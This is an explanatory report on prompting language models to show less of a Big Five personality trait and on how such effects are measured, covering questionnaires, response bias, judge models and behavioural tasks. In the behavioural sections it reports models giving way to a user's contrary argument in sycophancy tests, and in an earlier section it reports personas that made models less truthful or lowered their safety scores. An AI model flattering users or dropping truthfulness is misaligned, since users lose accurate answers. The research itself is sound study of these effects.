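# Negative persona induction in language models: does telling a model it lacks a trait work as well as telling it that it has one?

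## What does it mean to tell a model that it lacks a trait?

Negative persona induction means prompting a large language model to show less of a personality trait. A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting how a given text, the prompt, continues. With different prompts, the same model will answer a question shyly or boisterously. A prompt can encourage a trait ("you are an extraverted person") or discourage it ("you are not extraverted", "you are reserved", "do not be chatty"), but the two effects may not be equally strong.

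Positive induction means pushing a model towards a trait, and negative induction means pushing it away from the trait, whatever the wording of the prompt. "Negative" refers only to the direction of the push, so a prompt that makes a model more anxious is a positive induction even though hardly anyone wants that trait.

### Prompts, personas and traits

A persona prompt is any passage that describes who the model should be. It can go in the system prompt, which the developer writes and which comes before the conversation and applies to all of it, or in a user prompt, which is a message from the user. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025) put the persona in the system prompt. *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (Rajput, Song and colleagues, 2026) used the system prompt for the rules of a questionnaire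 and put the persona in the user prompt, which told the model to answer as if it were "positive in openness", and likewise for the other traits.

A persona prompt does not change a model's parameters. In their review of the field, *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2024) distinguish this kind of "inducing" from "editing", which alters the parameters through further training. The tendencies a model acquired in training therefore remain when it is prompted, and the prompt may reinforce or oppose them.

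*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) defines personality as characteristic patterns of thought, feeling and behaviour. A trait is one dimension along which these patterns vary. Whether language models have traits in this sense is disputed, so Serapio-García and colleagues call the traits they measure "synthetic". For this report, it is enough to say that a model shows a trait to the extent that its text resembles the text of a person who has it.

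Most of this research uses the Big Five, a model from psychology that places people on five continuous scales. It assumes that languages develop words for the differences people care about, so adjectives can mark both ends of each scale. Serapio-García and colleagues extended a standard list of 70 such adjectives to 104, and the adjectives below come from their list. A peer-reviewed version of their study, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

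| Trait | What it covers | High pole | Low pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | curiosity, creativity, readiness for new ideas | imaginative, creative, curious, spontaneous | unimaginative, uncreative, uninquisitive, predictable |
| Conscientiousness | diligence, self-control, attention to detail | organized, responsible, hardworking | disorganized, irresponsible, lazy |
| Extraversion | sociability, energy, boldness | talkative, bold, energetic, cheerful | silent, timid, unenergetic, gloomy |
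| Agreeableness | kindness, trust, cooperation | kind, trustful, cooperative, unselfish | unkind, distrustful, uncooperative, selfish |
| Neuroticism | anxiety and other negative emotion | anxious, irritable, depressed, emotionally unstable | easygoing, patient, happy, emotionally stable |

English often has no word for the low end of a trait except a negation of the high end. In the full list, nine of the twelve low markers for openness contain "un-", and eight of the eleven for agreeableness have a negating prefix. Neuroticism is the exception. Its low end has its own words, such as "calm" and "level-headed", while its high end includes negated words such as "unstable" and "discontented".

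### Two senses of "lacking"

On the usual questionnaire scale from 1 to 5, a person can lack extraversion in two ways. Someone with no preference for or against company scores about 3, while someone who avoids it scores 1. In *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022) interpret a 3 as an average personality or no tendency, and a 1 as a tendency as strong as a 5 but in the opposite direction.

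The same gap appears when a second model does the scoring. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), the scoring model's instructions describe extraversion only by its high pole (sociable, energetic, assertive) and set 3 as the score wherever the evidence in a dialogue is weak. A speaker who gives no sign of extraversion should therefore score 3. To score 1, the speaker has to show signs of the opposite, such as curt replies or reluctance to talk. A prompt that only removes a trait should therefore lead to a different score from one that installs its opposite, even if both succeed completely.

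### Five ways to ask for less extraversion

The simplest negative induction is the negation prompt, which names the trait and denies it, as in "You are not an extraverted person." This excludes the top of the scale but leaves the rest open, just as "not hot" can mean lukewarm or freezing. Fitz and colleagues list "not at all" among the qualifiers that can precede a trait adjective, so their method could have produced "I'm not at all talkative." For the low condition, they instead put "extremely" before adjectives describing the low end of the trait, because they wanted the strongest possible response.

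An opposite-pole prompt describes the other end of the trait without naming the trait itself, such as "You are quiet and reserved" or "You are introverted". *Personality-Driven Decision-Making in LLM-Based Autonomous Agents* (2025) induces one trait at a time in a "forward" or a "reverse" direction. The forward template for extraversion is "Imagine you are an extraverted person", with a fuller version that adds descriptors such as "outgoing" and "energetic". The reverse direction is meant to induce introversion. Jiang and colleagues also use antonyms to induce the low pole. The boundary between opposite-pole prompts and negation is not sharp. "Unkind", for example, has the form of a denial, but an unkind person is much worse than one who is not especially kind.

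A graded prompt specifies a degree, either on the trait's scale or through adjectives. "You are extremely low in extraversion" names the trait and gives a position on its scale. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, used similar wording ("very low Extraversion") and added instructions on how such a person behaves, so their treatment combines a description with an order. Serapio-García and colleagues attached the degree to the adjectives. Their nine levels run from "extremely" plus a low adjective, through "neither" the low one "nor" the high one, to "extremely" plus a high adjective. At level 4, just below the middle, the persona's self-description includes "a bit introverted, a bit unenergetic, a bit silent". This prompt uses opposite-pole vocabulary, but the shift it describes is hardly larger than the one a negation might describe.

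Sample statements leave the model to infer the trait. In the questionnaire that Jiang and colleagues assembled, agreeing with "Feel comfortable around people" counts for extraversion and agreeing with "Let things proceed at their own pace" counts against it, so a low-extraversion prompt could consist of statements like "You let things proceed at their own pace." Wen and colleagues class prompts built from examples or answered questionnaire items as implicit, and those built from adjectives and descriptions as explicit. They think examples have the advantage of showing the model how to act in particular situations. For the low pole, that guidance can be indirect, since many talkative people also let things take their course. A prompt made of questionnaire items can also give away the answers to the questionnaire that later scores the model. Rajput and colleagues met the same problem when they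 put questionnaire answers into training material, so they used roughly half the items for training and the rest for testing.

Finally, a prohibition is an instruction about behavior, such as "Do not be chatty, and do not start new topics." It does not describe what the model is like. The model could comply by giving shorter replies that are still warm and excitable, and its answers to a questionnaire about parties and crowds might not change.

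Telling a model that it lacks a trait and telling it that it has the opposite trait are different treatments, and pooling them can be misleading. Suppose a model scores 4 for extraversion at baseline, with no persona prompt. If "you are not extraverted" lowers the score to 3 and "you are extremely introverted" lowers it to 1, the model has complied fully with both prompts. Someone who compared the two shifts could wrongly conclude that language models handle negation badly, when the shifts differ because the prompts describe different trait levels. Fitz and colleagues also used a medium condition, in which they prompted models for a trait level that was neither high nor low. This moved scores towards 3, and because the models did not start at 3, it changed their behaviour too. For a model that starts out highly agreeable, a prompt for average agreeableness is therefore a negative induction,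 even though it contains no negative words.

### Direction and desirability

The direction of a prompt is the way it pushes along the scale. Its desirability is whether people would welcome the result. The two are easy to confuse, and the literature uses "positive" for both. Rajput and colleagues use it to mean high, so their prompt "positive in neuroticism" asks for more neuroticism. *LMLPA* (2024), a method for assessing personality from a model's language, uses it to mean good, so its "positive" markers of neuroticism are "calm", "relaxed" and "stable", which describe the low end. For the other four of the five traits, the two meanings usually coincide, because people generally prefer the high end.

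A harmful persona can combine low levels of some traits with high levels of others. Fitz and colleagues built one by lowering agreeableness and conscientiousness and raising neuroticism, all unwelcome changes. With this persona, GPT-4.1 lost 26.4 percentage points on commonsense morality questions and Llama-3-70B lost 22.0, while both lost less than 3 points on a general knowledge test.

Whether a trait is desirable also depends on the task. Chen and colleagues had models judge whether documents were relevant to search queries, and personas low in agreeableness matched human judges more consistently than the unprompted models did. With DeepSeek-v3 reasoning step by step on one of the test collections, agreement corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement) rose from 0.275 to 0.308. The gain is modest, but it means that a critical, unaccommodating model is sometimes more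 useful. Personas low in conscientiousness gave the best balance between overconfidence and underconfidence in the same study, but in experiments by Fitz and colleagues, low conscientiousness lowered models' scores on safety tests by 20 to 40 points. For comparing prompts, "desirable" should therefore mean only the end of the scale towards which developers train their assistants. For example, Wen and colleagues describe researchers who trained GPT-3 on questionnaire answers chosen for higher agreeableness and lower neuroticism.

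Neuroticism and agreeableness make a useful comparison because lowering either is a negative induction, but less neuroticism is desirable in an assistant and less agreeableness usually is not. An experimenter could push each trait in both directions with prompts of the same form, then subtract the size of the drop in score from the size of the rise to get the asymmetry, A. A should have the same sign for both traits if a prompt's effectiveness depends on direction, and opposite signs if it depends on desirability.

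Both influences may be at work, and a little algebra separates them. Let *a* be the part of the asymmetry that comes from direction and *b* the part that comes from desirability:

A(agreeableness) = *a* + *b*

A(neuroticism) = *a* − *b*

Half the sum of the two asymmetries gives *a*, and half their difference gives *b*. With invented numbers, if agreeableness can rise by 0.5 and fall by 2.5, its asymmetry is −2.0, and if neuroticism can rise by 2.3 and fall by 0.7, its asymmetry is +1.6. Then *a* is −0.2 and *b* is −1.8, so nearly all of the asymmetry is due to desirability. The opposite signs of the two asymmetries are enough to show that desirability matters, and the sign of *b* gives a first hint of why. A negative *b* means larger shifts towards the undesirable end, which we would expect if the model already sits near the desirable end and has little room to move further that way. A positive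 *b* would mean that prompts work better when they push in the same direction as training.

The algebra assumes that the two traits are otherwise alike, which the adjective lists make doubtful. A low-neuroticism prompt built from them uses plain words ("calm, patient, happy"), while a low-agreeableness prompt uses negated ones ("unkind, uncooperative, unsympathetic"). If models respond less to negated words than to plain ones, the two traits will differ because of vocabulary, and the difference will look like an effect of desirability. A cleaner experiment would use one form throughout ("you are not agreeable", "you are not neurotic") and then repeat the comparison with another form. The other traits cannot replace neuroticism in this comparison. Extraversion alone cannot distinguish the two accounts, and an average over all five traits mixes four whose high end is mostly welcome with one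 whose high end is not.

*Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models* (2024), which uses pairs of opposed adjectives to find traits inside a model, gives an example of a plain persona prompt, "You are an extraverted and neurotic person". The reply showed extraversion but not neuroticism. The prompt asserted both traits, so the difference between asserting and denying a trait cannot explain why only one appeared. This is a single example, however, and the question, whether to approach an influential stranger at a social event, invites a sociable answer.

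Developers need to know which account is right because they often want a persona to lack a trait, such as a tendency to flatter or chatter. Fitz and colleagues suggest low extraversion for legal advice, partly because prompts for high extraversion made the models they tested less truthful. If negative inductions are weak in general, a developer who wants low extraversion should look for another method. If they are weak only when they push a trait in a direction that training discourages, a request for less anxiety should work well, but a request for less warmth may not.

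This question matters more to researchers who use models to simulate people, since a population has members at both ends of every scale. Five traits with two settings each make 32 profiles, and 31 of those contain at least one low setting. Rajput and colleagues counted a profile as reproduced only when all five traits were correct, and none of their models, the largest of which was GPT-3.5, reproduced more than 3 of the 32, with or without further training. They did not trace the failures to the low settings. But if low settings work less well than high ones, a simulated population will cluster towards the high end, and its members will appear more sociable and more anxious in a survey than the researcher specified.

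## How is the effect of a negative prompt measured?

To compare the effects of negative and positive prompts, an experimenter has to score the model without a persona and under each prompt. The score can come from a questionnaire the model answers about itself, statements it accepts or rejects, open answers rated by a person or a second model, or a task in which the model makes choices. The choice of instrument affects the comparison because several common measurement errors distort the results of negative prompts more than those of positive ones.

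### Questionnaires

In a self-report questionnaire, the model rates its agreement with a series of statements, usually from 1 ("disagree strongly") to 5 ("agree strongly"). Agreeing with a forward-keyed item raises the trait score, and agreeing with a reverse-keyed item lowers it. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed.

An answer *r* scores *r* on a forward-keyed item and 6 − *r* on a reverse-keyed item, where a 5 becomes a 1. The trait score is the average over all the items. If a prompt has made a model less neurotic, the model should disagree that it worries and agree that it keeps its cool. A model that has only become more inclined to disagree would disagree with both statements.

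Acquiescence, a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, causes the opposite problem. Suppose a questionnaire for extraversion has five items of each kind, and a model answers 5 to all ten. Five items then score 5 and five score 1, so the average is 3. The table compares this model with four others.

| Model | Answer to forward-keyed items | Answer to reverse-keyed items | Trait score | Standard deviation of the item scores |
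|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with everything | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Disagrees with everything | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Neutral on everything | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Fully extraverted | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Fully introverted | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Judging by trait scores alone, the first three models appear to have the same average personality. The first two have a standard deviation of 2, the largest possible on this scale, which is a warning that their scores may be misleading. It is only a warning, because a person who loves parties but hates speaking in meetings will also have mixed scores.

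Comparing the two kinds of item is a sharper test. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, treat each answer as the sum of a trait, a response bias and noise. The trait pushes answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items in opposite directions, while the bias pushes them in the same direction. If *F* is the average answer to the forward-keyed items and *R* the average answer to the reverse-keyed items, before any reversal, then on a scale from 1 to 5:

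trait = 3 + (*F* − *R*) / 2

bias = (*F* + *R*) / 2 − 3

These formulas matter for negation prompts because a prompt full of "not" might simply make a model disagree with items more often. In a hypothetical example, *F* is 4.4 and *R* is 2.4 at baseline, which gives a trait score of 4.0 and a bias of +0.4. After the prompt "you are not extraverted", *F* is 3.0 and *R* is 1.0, so the trait score is still 4.0 but the bias is −1.0. On a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items, the extraversion score would fall from 4.4 to 3.0, and the experimenter would wrongly report that the prompt had lowered extraversion.

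Response bias is common in models. Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models without persona prompts and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. People who agreed more with the forward-keyed items agreed less with the reverse-keyed ones, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 across the five traits. Among the models, the correlations were positive, between 0.61 and 0.81. Bias accounted for 81 to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16% between people. Five models gave every item the same number, but the correlations stayed positive when these models were excluded. Larger open models were barely less biased than small ones. The ten proprietary models were less biased but still outside the human range.

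These figures describe differences between unprompted models, whereas a comparison of prompts measures changes within one model, so they don't show that most of a persona prompt's effect is bias. A constant tendency to agree cancels when the experimenter subtracts one score from another, unless answers hit the end of the scale. Even a changing tendency cancels if forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items have equal weight. The risk comes from questionnaires keyed mostly in one direction, and Meyer and colleagues note that many widely used instruments have few or no reverse-keyed items.

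Scoring also needs a rule for missing answers. When asked to rate its anxiety, a model may refuse and respond that it has no feelings. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) describes a procedure that repeats unanswered items and records them as missing if the model still gives no usable answer. Replacing a refusal with a 3 would make it look like an average rating.

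### Yes or no

In a simpler form of self-report, the model only answers whether it accepts each statement. The score is the share of statements it accepts, or the probability it assigns to "yes". If the negative prompt works, the model accepts fewer statements that describe the high end of the trait and more that describe the low end.

A list of statements for the model to accept or reject cannot distinguish lacking a trait from having its opposite if every statement expresses the trait. For example, an extraverted model accepts "I love large parties", and an introverted one accepts "I avoid company whenever I can". A model with no particular feeling about company can reject both, and so can a model that rejects everything. If the list contains only statements like the first, the other three models all score zero, and the experimenter cannot tell the effect of a negation prompt from that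 of an opposite-pole prompt.

Adding statements that describe the low end of the trait distinguishes the introverted model from the neutral one and the one that habitually says no. Telling those two apart requires pairs of statements that cannot both be false, such as "I prefer company at least half the time" and "I prefer company less than half the time". In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) use a similar check in a graded questionnaire, measuring acquiescence with pairs of antonyms.

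### Baseline and room to move

With any instrument, the size of an effect depends on the model's baseline, because a score can move in either direction only as far as the end of the scale. A model that starts near the top cannot rise far.

Suppose a model scores 4.4 for agreeableness on a scale from 1 to 5. A positive prompt raises the score to 4.8, and a negative prompt lowers it to 2.4.

| | Positive prompt | Negative prompt |
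|---|---|---|
| Score after the prompt | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Raw change | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Room to move | 5 − 4.4 = 0.6 | 4.4 − 1 = 3.4 |
| Share of the room used | 0.4 / 0.6 = 67% | 2.0 / 3.4 = 59% |

The negative prompt is five times as strong as the positive one when measured by raw change, but slightly weaker when measured by share of the available room. The raw change is a better guide to how different the model will seem to a user. The share is closer to a measure of how fully the model complied, provided that the prompt asked for the extreme. Miehling and colleagues (2024) divide the change by the whole scale in their steerability index, which ranks the prompts in the same order as raw change does (here 10% for the positive prompt and 50% for the negative).

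The share is unreliable when the score has little room to move. On a ten-item questionnaire, changing one answer by one point moves the trait score by 0.1, which is 17% of the upward room in this example but only 3% of the downward room. The positive prompt's lead of eight percentage points is therefore smaller than the effect of changing a single answer. The share can also mislead when a prompt's target is not the end of the scale. If "you are not agreeable" means only a 3, the target is 1.4 points below the baseline, and a fall of 2.0 overshoots it. Experimenters should state each prompt's target before choosing the denominator.

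The baseline depends on how the experimenter obtains it. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, used three default system prompts: an empty one, "You are a helpful assistant" and "Respond to instructions". All three leave the model to answer as an assistant, whereas a persona prompt usually makes it answer as a person, and that change alone can move the score. Plisiecki and colleagues asked models to rate statements about distress, first as themselves and then as a typical person. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quarter of models least willing to claim such experiences averaged 0.19 as themselves and 0.47 as a typical person. In the most willing quarter, the average rose only from 0.54 to 0.58.

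For neuroticism, then, part of a positive prompt's apparent strength may come from the words "you are a person". The prompt "you are a calm person" would have two opposite effects, because the human role raises reports of distress and the calmness lowers them. The net change could be close to zero even if the model followed the description perfectly. Adding a second baseline with no trait content ("you are a person") would separate the two effects.

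### Open answers and judge models

An experimenter can ask a model how it would spend a free evening and have someone rate the reply, instead of asking the model to describe itself. The definition of success depends on the rating scheme. On the five-point scale described earlier, a reply with no sign of extraversion scores 3, which is full success for a negation prompt. If raters only mark the trait as present or absent, both that reply and an openly hostile one count as "absent".

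Judge models may also be better at recognising that a trait is present than at recognising that it is absent. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, asked five models whether each Big Five trait was present in essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts by people with known trait labels. A short prompt stated only the task. A richer one added a description of the trait, typical behaviour and lists of adjectives. The richer prompts almost always raised recall for "present" texts (the share that a model marked as present) and lowered recall for "absent" texts (the share that it marked as absent).

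Richer prompts did nearly eliminate unusable outputs, and they helped where a model already leaned towards "absent". With the richer prompt, Mistral became about equally good at recognising high and low agreeableness in the Facebook texts. But only 13 of 135 experiments, with either prompt, reached a modest F1 score (which combines recall with precision) of at least 0.5 for both labels.

The wording of the richer prompt may explain part of the bias. Its template gives adjectives for both answers but describes behaviour at length only for "present". A version with equally long descriptions of both would show how much this matters. The labels also complicate the result because, as the researchers point out, many of the Facebook authors labelled "absent" were mildly high on the trait, so a judge that detected the trait in their texts was not always wrong. Only four small open models received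 the richer prompt, and GPT-4 was tested only with a short one.

A bias towards finding traits present is also different from a bias towards desirable traits. In earlier work that Di Cursi and colleagues review, Derner and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 often rated people's traits as high and rarely as low, while Ganesan and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3 favoured desirable answers such as high openness and low neuroticism. For neuroticism, the two biases have opposite effects, since the first leads a judge to find too much anxiety and the second too little.

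All these judges rated texts by people, so applying the results to replies by persona-prompted models is an inference. Such replies may be easier to rate, because a model told to be extremely extraverted can exaggerate. Still, a simple calculation shows the effect of a bias towards judging a trait to be present. Suppose half of a model's unprompted replies are sociable, a positive prompt makes all of them sociable, and a negative prompt makes none of them sociable. A judge rates 90% of the sociable replies as sociable, but also 40% of the others.

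| | Truly sociable | Judged sociable |
|---|---|---|
| No persona prompt | 50% | 65% |
| Positive prompt | 100% | 90% |
| Negative prompt | 0% | 40% |

Both prompts worked perfectly, and the judge's figures show equal raw changes of 25 percentage points. But in those figures the negative prompt appears to have left 40% of the replies sociable, while the positive prompt appears to have failed on only 10%. Expressing each change as a share of the largest change possible is even more misleading. The positive prompt then appears to achieve 25 of 35 available points (71%), and the negative prompt 25 of 65 (38%). An experimenter who reported only these shares would conclude that negative prompts work about half as well as positive ones.

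The experimenter can correct this error by first testing the judge on replies already known to show or lack the trait. Here, subtracting the false-alarm rate of 40% from each figure and dividing by 50% (the difference between 90% and 40%) recovers the true values. The test set should include neutral replies as well as ones that show the opposite trait. A judge is more likely to read sociability into a neutral reply than into a curt one, so the bias would probably understate the effect of negation prompts more than that of opposite-pole prompts.

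Human raters provide another check. In the study by Derner and colleagues, outside raters and the writers' own partners judged personality more accurately than GPT-4 did. But raters also need instructions that describe both ends of the scale, or they may make the same mistake.

Researchers can also study replies without a judge. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, took 104 real requests for advice or conversation, each with five possible replies, from an existing dataset. Its developers had asked 681 people how closely the replies matched their own thinking, and linked a reply to a trait if people high in that trait identified with it. Song and colleagues then measured how probable each reply was for a model. A successful negative induction should make replies linked to the trait less probable relative to the others. The links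 mark only the presence of a trait, so a drop in probability alone cannot show whether the model is neutral or has the opposite trait.

### Self-description and behaviour

Song and colleagues used this method to compare what models report about themselves with what they are likely to write. For each of eight open models, they ranked the Big Five traits by strength, once from the model's questionnaire answers and once from the probabilities it assigned to replies. Two questionnaires of different lengths produced similar rankings (average correlation 0.77). The rankings from the longer questionnaire and from the reply probabilities agreed much less (average correlation 0.26), and for some models the correlation was negative.

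One reason is that questionnaire items make their purpose obvious. Models could usually tell which trait an item measured, but they did little better than chance with the realistic replies. When the researchers replaced "is talkative" with "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say", and disguised the other items in the same way, models answered items for the same trait less consistently. Obvious wording is a particular problem for negation prompts. A model told "you are not talkative" can reject the item "is talkative" by matching the word, without any change in how much it would write, so disguised items would be a harder test.

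Song and colleagues also gave models demographic personas, such as an age group or a political orientation, and measured shifts in values. The shifts in questionnaire answers resembled real differences between groups of people, but the shifts in reply probabilities did not. A model can therefore produce a convincing questionnaire profile and still give replies that do not fit it. The result does not show that trait prompts leave a model's writing unchanged, because the personas described social groups rather than traits and the study used fixed replies rather than free conversation.

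Behavioural tasks test the gap more directly. Han and colleagues gave 12 instruction-tuned models personas high in agreeableness or self-regulation, the ability to control oneself in pursuit of a goal. One agreeableness prompt read, "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." The researchers also used two other prompt formats and compared the results with those of default prompts.

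To measure sycophancy, researchers asked a model for a yes-or-no judgment on a moral dilemma, then asked again after a user had argued for the opposite answer. The score was how often the model switched to the user's view. To measure risk-taking, they asked the model how many of 32 face-down cards it would turn over, given that some cards gained points and others lost points and ended the game. In people, agreeableness is associated with more sycophancy, and self-regulation with less risk-taking.

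The personas had a strong effect on questionnaire scores and almost none on task scores. Han and colleagues tested how well each score predicted whether a model had received a persona. In the agreeableness experiment, the coefficients were about 3.6 to 4.4 for self-reported agreeableness, depending on the prompt format, and −0.05 to 0.32 for sycophancy. In the self-regulation experiment, they were 2.2 to 2.9 for the questionnaire and −0.14 to 0.20 for risk-taking, and none of the risk-taking coefficients was distinguishable from zero. Because the coefficients measure how well a score predicts the persona rather than how far the score moved, they cannot be converted into the share of the available room that a score moved.

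The tasks gave a persona little room to affect the answers. A model could reply only with one word or one number. The card task also told it to maximise its points, which gave it a reason to calculate the best answer whatever its persona. The traits were also only loosely related to the tasks. For example, an agreeable person may be kind to someone and still disagree with them about a moral dilemma.

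The more serious gap for negative prompts is that Han and colleagues tested only personas that raised the trait, not a disagreeable or an impulsive one. Successfully lowering agreeableness should make a model switch to the user's view less often, and lowering self-regulation should make it turn over more cards. Models may start far from the middle on these measures, so a null result in one direction does not predict a null result in the other. For example, if a model already gives way to the user in most cases, an agreeableness prompt can't increase sycophancy much, but a disagreeableness prompt could still reduce it substantially.

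The absence of a trait also scores differently on behavioural scales. A model that lacks a trait scores about 3 on a questionnaire, but a model that never gives way on the sycophancy task scores 0%, the bottom of the scale. Full compliance with the negation prompt "you are not sycophantic" or the prohibition "do not flatter the user" would therefore mean a score of 0% on the behavioural task. Because prohibitions are orders about conduct, a behavioural task measures their effect better than a questionnaire does.

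### The case for questionnaires

Some of the same researchers later argued in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) that the Big Five had been the wrong questionnaire, because correlations between broad traits and specific behaviours rarely exceed 0.20 even in people. They therefore also tried questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts an action from a person's attitudes and intentions towards that action. For instance, they asked whether a model intended to turn over cards carefully in this game, rather than whether it was cautious in general.

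One study tested 11 models on sycophancy, risk-taking, honesty about their own confidence, and implicit bias. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to specific questions predicted behaviour on the first three tasks with an average correlation of 0.40, similar to the figure for people. The best Big Five traits had a correlation of only about 0.07. But on implicit bias, models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more of them.

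Much of this success depended on having the questions and the task in the same conversation. In separate conversations, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty and from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive relation overall. For sycophancy, at least, the earlier answers seem to have influenced the behaviour they were supposed to predict. Giving a model a negative prompt, then a questionnaire and then a task in the same conversation could therefore make the prompt look more effective than it is. Running the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, each with the persona prompt, avoids this.

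Kocielnik and colleagues gave the models 30 varied personas. Self-reports became more consistent between conversations in three quarters of the combinations of model and task, but no model that had lost the link between self-report and behaviour regained it. The personas were not matched pairs with high and low levels of a trait, so this result, like that of Han and colleagues, does not show whether negative prompts change behaviour more or less than positive ones.

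Plisiecki and colleagues accept that questionnaires designed for people may not measure the same things in models, but they would rather build better ones than give up the method. Their questionnaire measures how readily a model claims distress and other "unsafe" experiences, and how far it describes itself as warm and absorbed in what it does. It includes repeated items, reverse-keyed items and antonym pairs, and they wrote three versions of every item to check whether the results depended on wording. Scores for the same quality correlated at 0.84 across versions, and scores taken eight months apart correlated at 0.93.

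These figures show that self-reports are stable enough to measure, but the scores can still be biased. Only four of the 24 items on each scale are reverse-keyed, and the researchers found that raw scores still had a correlation of about 0.6 with a tendency to agree. They could adjust for this tendency statistically, but only with a four-item index. They also limit their claims to how models present themselves, and do not say that the scores predict behaviour.

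A researcher who simulates survey respondents needs personas that answer surveys correctly, so a negative prompt that changes only questionnaire answers may be good enough. But a developer who wants a less flattering assistant needs to know how often it gives way to a user, and asking it how agreeable it is is a poor substitute for measuring that.

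## What does a study that reports only positive induction leave unknown?

A study that tests only positive induction can show that a prompt raised a score, but it cannot easily show whether the model responded to the trait in the prompt or merely to having a persona. Jiang and colleagues published enough detail for readers to examine this problem. They ran their main experiments on GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), so their numbers are not a guide to current models, but later researchers have adopted both their questionnaire and their prompting method.

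### The questionnaire and the prompts

The questionnaire, called the Machine Personality Inventory (MPI), consists of statements such as "You love large parties", which the model rates from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate". Most statements come from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public collection of questionnaire items. The prompting experiments used a version with 120 items, 24 per trait. For each trait, Jiang and colleagues reported the average and standard deviation of the item scores.

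Jiang and colleagues' prompting method, Personality Prompting (P²), builds a persona in three steps. The experimenter first writes a plain sentence that names the trait, such as "You are an extraversive person," then replaces the name with words that psychologists associate with the trait, such as "outgoing" and "talkative". Finally, the target model expands these words into a short portrait of such a person, which precedes every questionnaire item. Jiang and colleagues expected a series of descriptive sentences to work better than a single instruction.

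For the low end of a trait, a language model supplied the antonyms in the second step of P², so the negative version is an opposite-pole prompt. The P² paper reports no test of "You are not an extraverted person", so its results don't show how well negation works.

The paper compares P² with two simpler methods. One uses only the plain sentence from P²'s first step, called the naive prompt. The other searches a list of candidate words for the three that work best for each trait, using a smaller model and a 15-item questionnaire to speed up the search. For all three methods, every questionnaire result in the paper, including the appendix, comes from a prompt that asked for more of a trait.

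### Off-target shifts

Measuring only the trait that the naive prompt names makes the prompt look successful but misses its effect on other traits. "You are a conscientious person" raised conscientiousness from 3.83 to 4.96, with the top score on 23 items and one point less on the remaining item. But conscientiousness also rose to 4.79 when the prompt asked for openness or extraversion, and to 4.92 when it asked for agreeableness, which is only one point on one item below the result of asking for conscientiousness itself.

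An off-target shift is a change in a trait that the prompt did not mention. The appendix gives the scores for all five traits under every prompt, so readers can compare a trait's score when the prompt requested it with its score when the prompt requested something else. In the table, "other prompts" means the prompts for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, except the one for the trait being scored. The last column gives the same comparison for P².

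| Trait | No persona | Naive prompt for this trait | Average under other naive prompts | Gain from naming the trait (naive) | Gain from naming the trait (P²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.50 | 4.12 | 3.75 | +0.37 | +1.00 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.83 | 4.96 | 4.83 | +0.13 | +0.66 |
| Extraversion | 4.00 | 4.58 | 3.68 | +0.90 | +1.11 |
| Agreeableness | 3.58 | 4.46 | 4.65 | −0.19 | +0.72 |
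| Neuroticism | 3.12 | 2.83 | 1.55 | +1.28 | +1.96 |

With the naive prompt, the model scored higher on agreeableness when asked for openness, conscientiousness or extraversion than when asked for agreeableness. Extraversion rose when the prompt named it but fell below the baseline under most of the other prompts, so the model did not simply score high on every trait. The scores generally tended towards those of a well-adjusted person who is organised, kind and calm, but only moderately outgoing.

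"You are a neurotic person" had the largest specific effect of any naive prompt. It left the model's neuroticism score at 2.83, which is 1.28 points higher than when the prompt asked for something else. Those other prompts lowered the score to between 1.42 and 1.67. The neuroticism prompt seems to be the one failure because 2.83 is below the baseline of 3.12, but that drop is too small to interpret with confidence. Two of the 24 answers moving from one end of the scale to the other would have produced a larger one. One explanation for these scores is that having a persona made the model describe a calm person, and the word "neurotic" cancelled most of that change.

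Some of the off-target shifts may be legitimate, because traits are not fully independent in people. For example, it could be reasonable to expect an "agreeable" person to be fairly conscientious too. This explanation works less well for the neuroticism prompt, which raised conscientiousness to 4.29 and agreeableness to 4.08, since an anxious, irritable person would not obviously be high in either trait.

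The baseline may be part of the problem. Without a persona, GPT-3.5's item scores had standard deviations between 1.22 and 1.76, depending on the trait, compared with about 1.0 for the average person. In a separate check, Jiang and colleagues asked the model to explain its answers. In the five examples they print, it agreed that it had a vivid imagination, loved large parties and had a forgiving nature, but also that it tended to be lazy and disliked itself. Five examples prove little, but they fit a model that agrees with most statements, and such a model scores near the middle on a balanced questionnaire. A persona could then raise conscientiousness just by making the answers more consistent.

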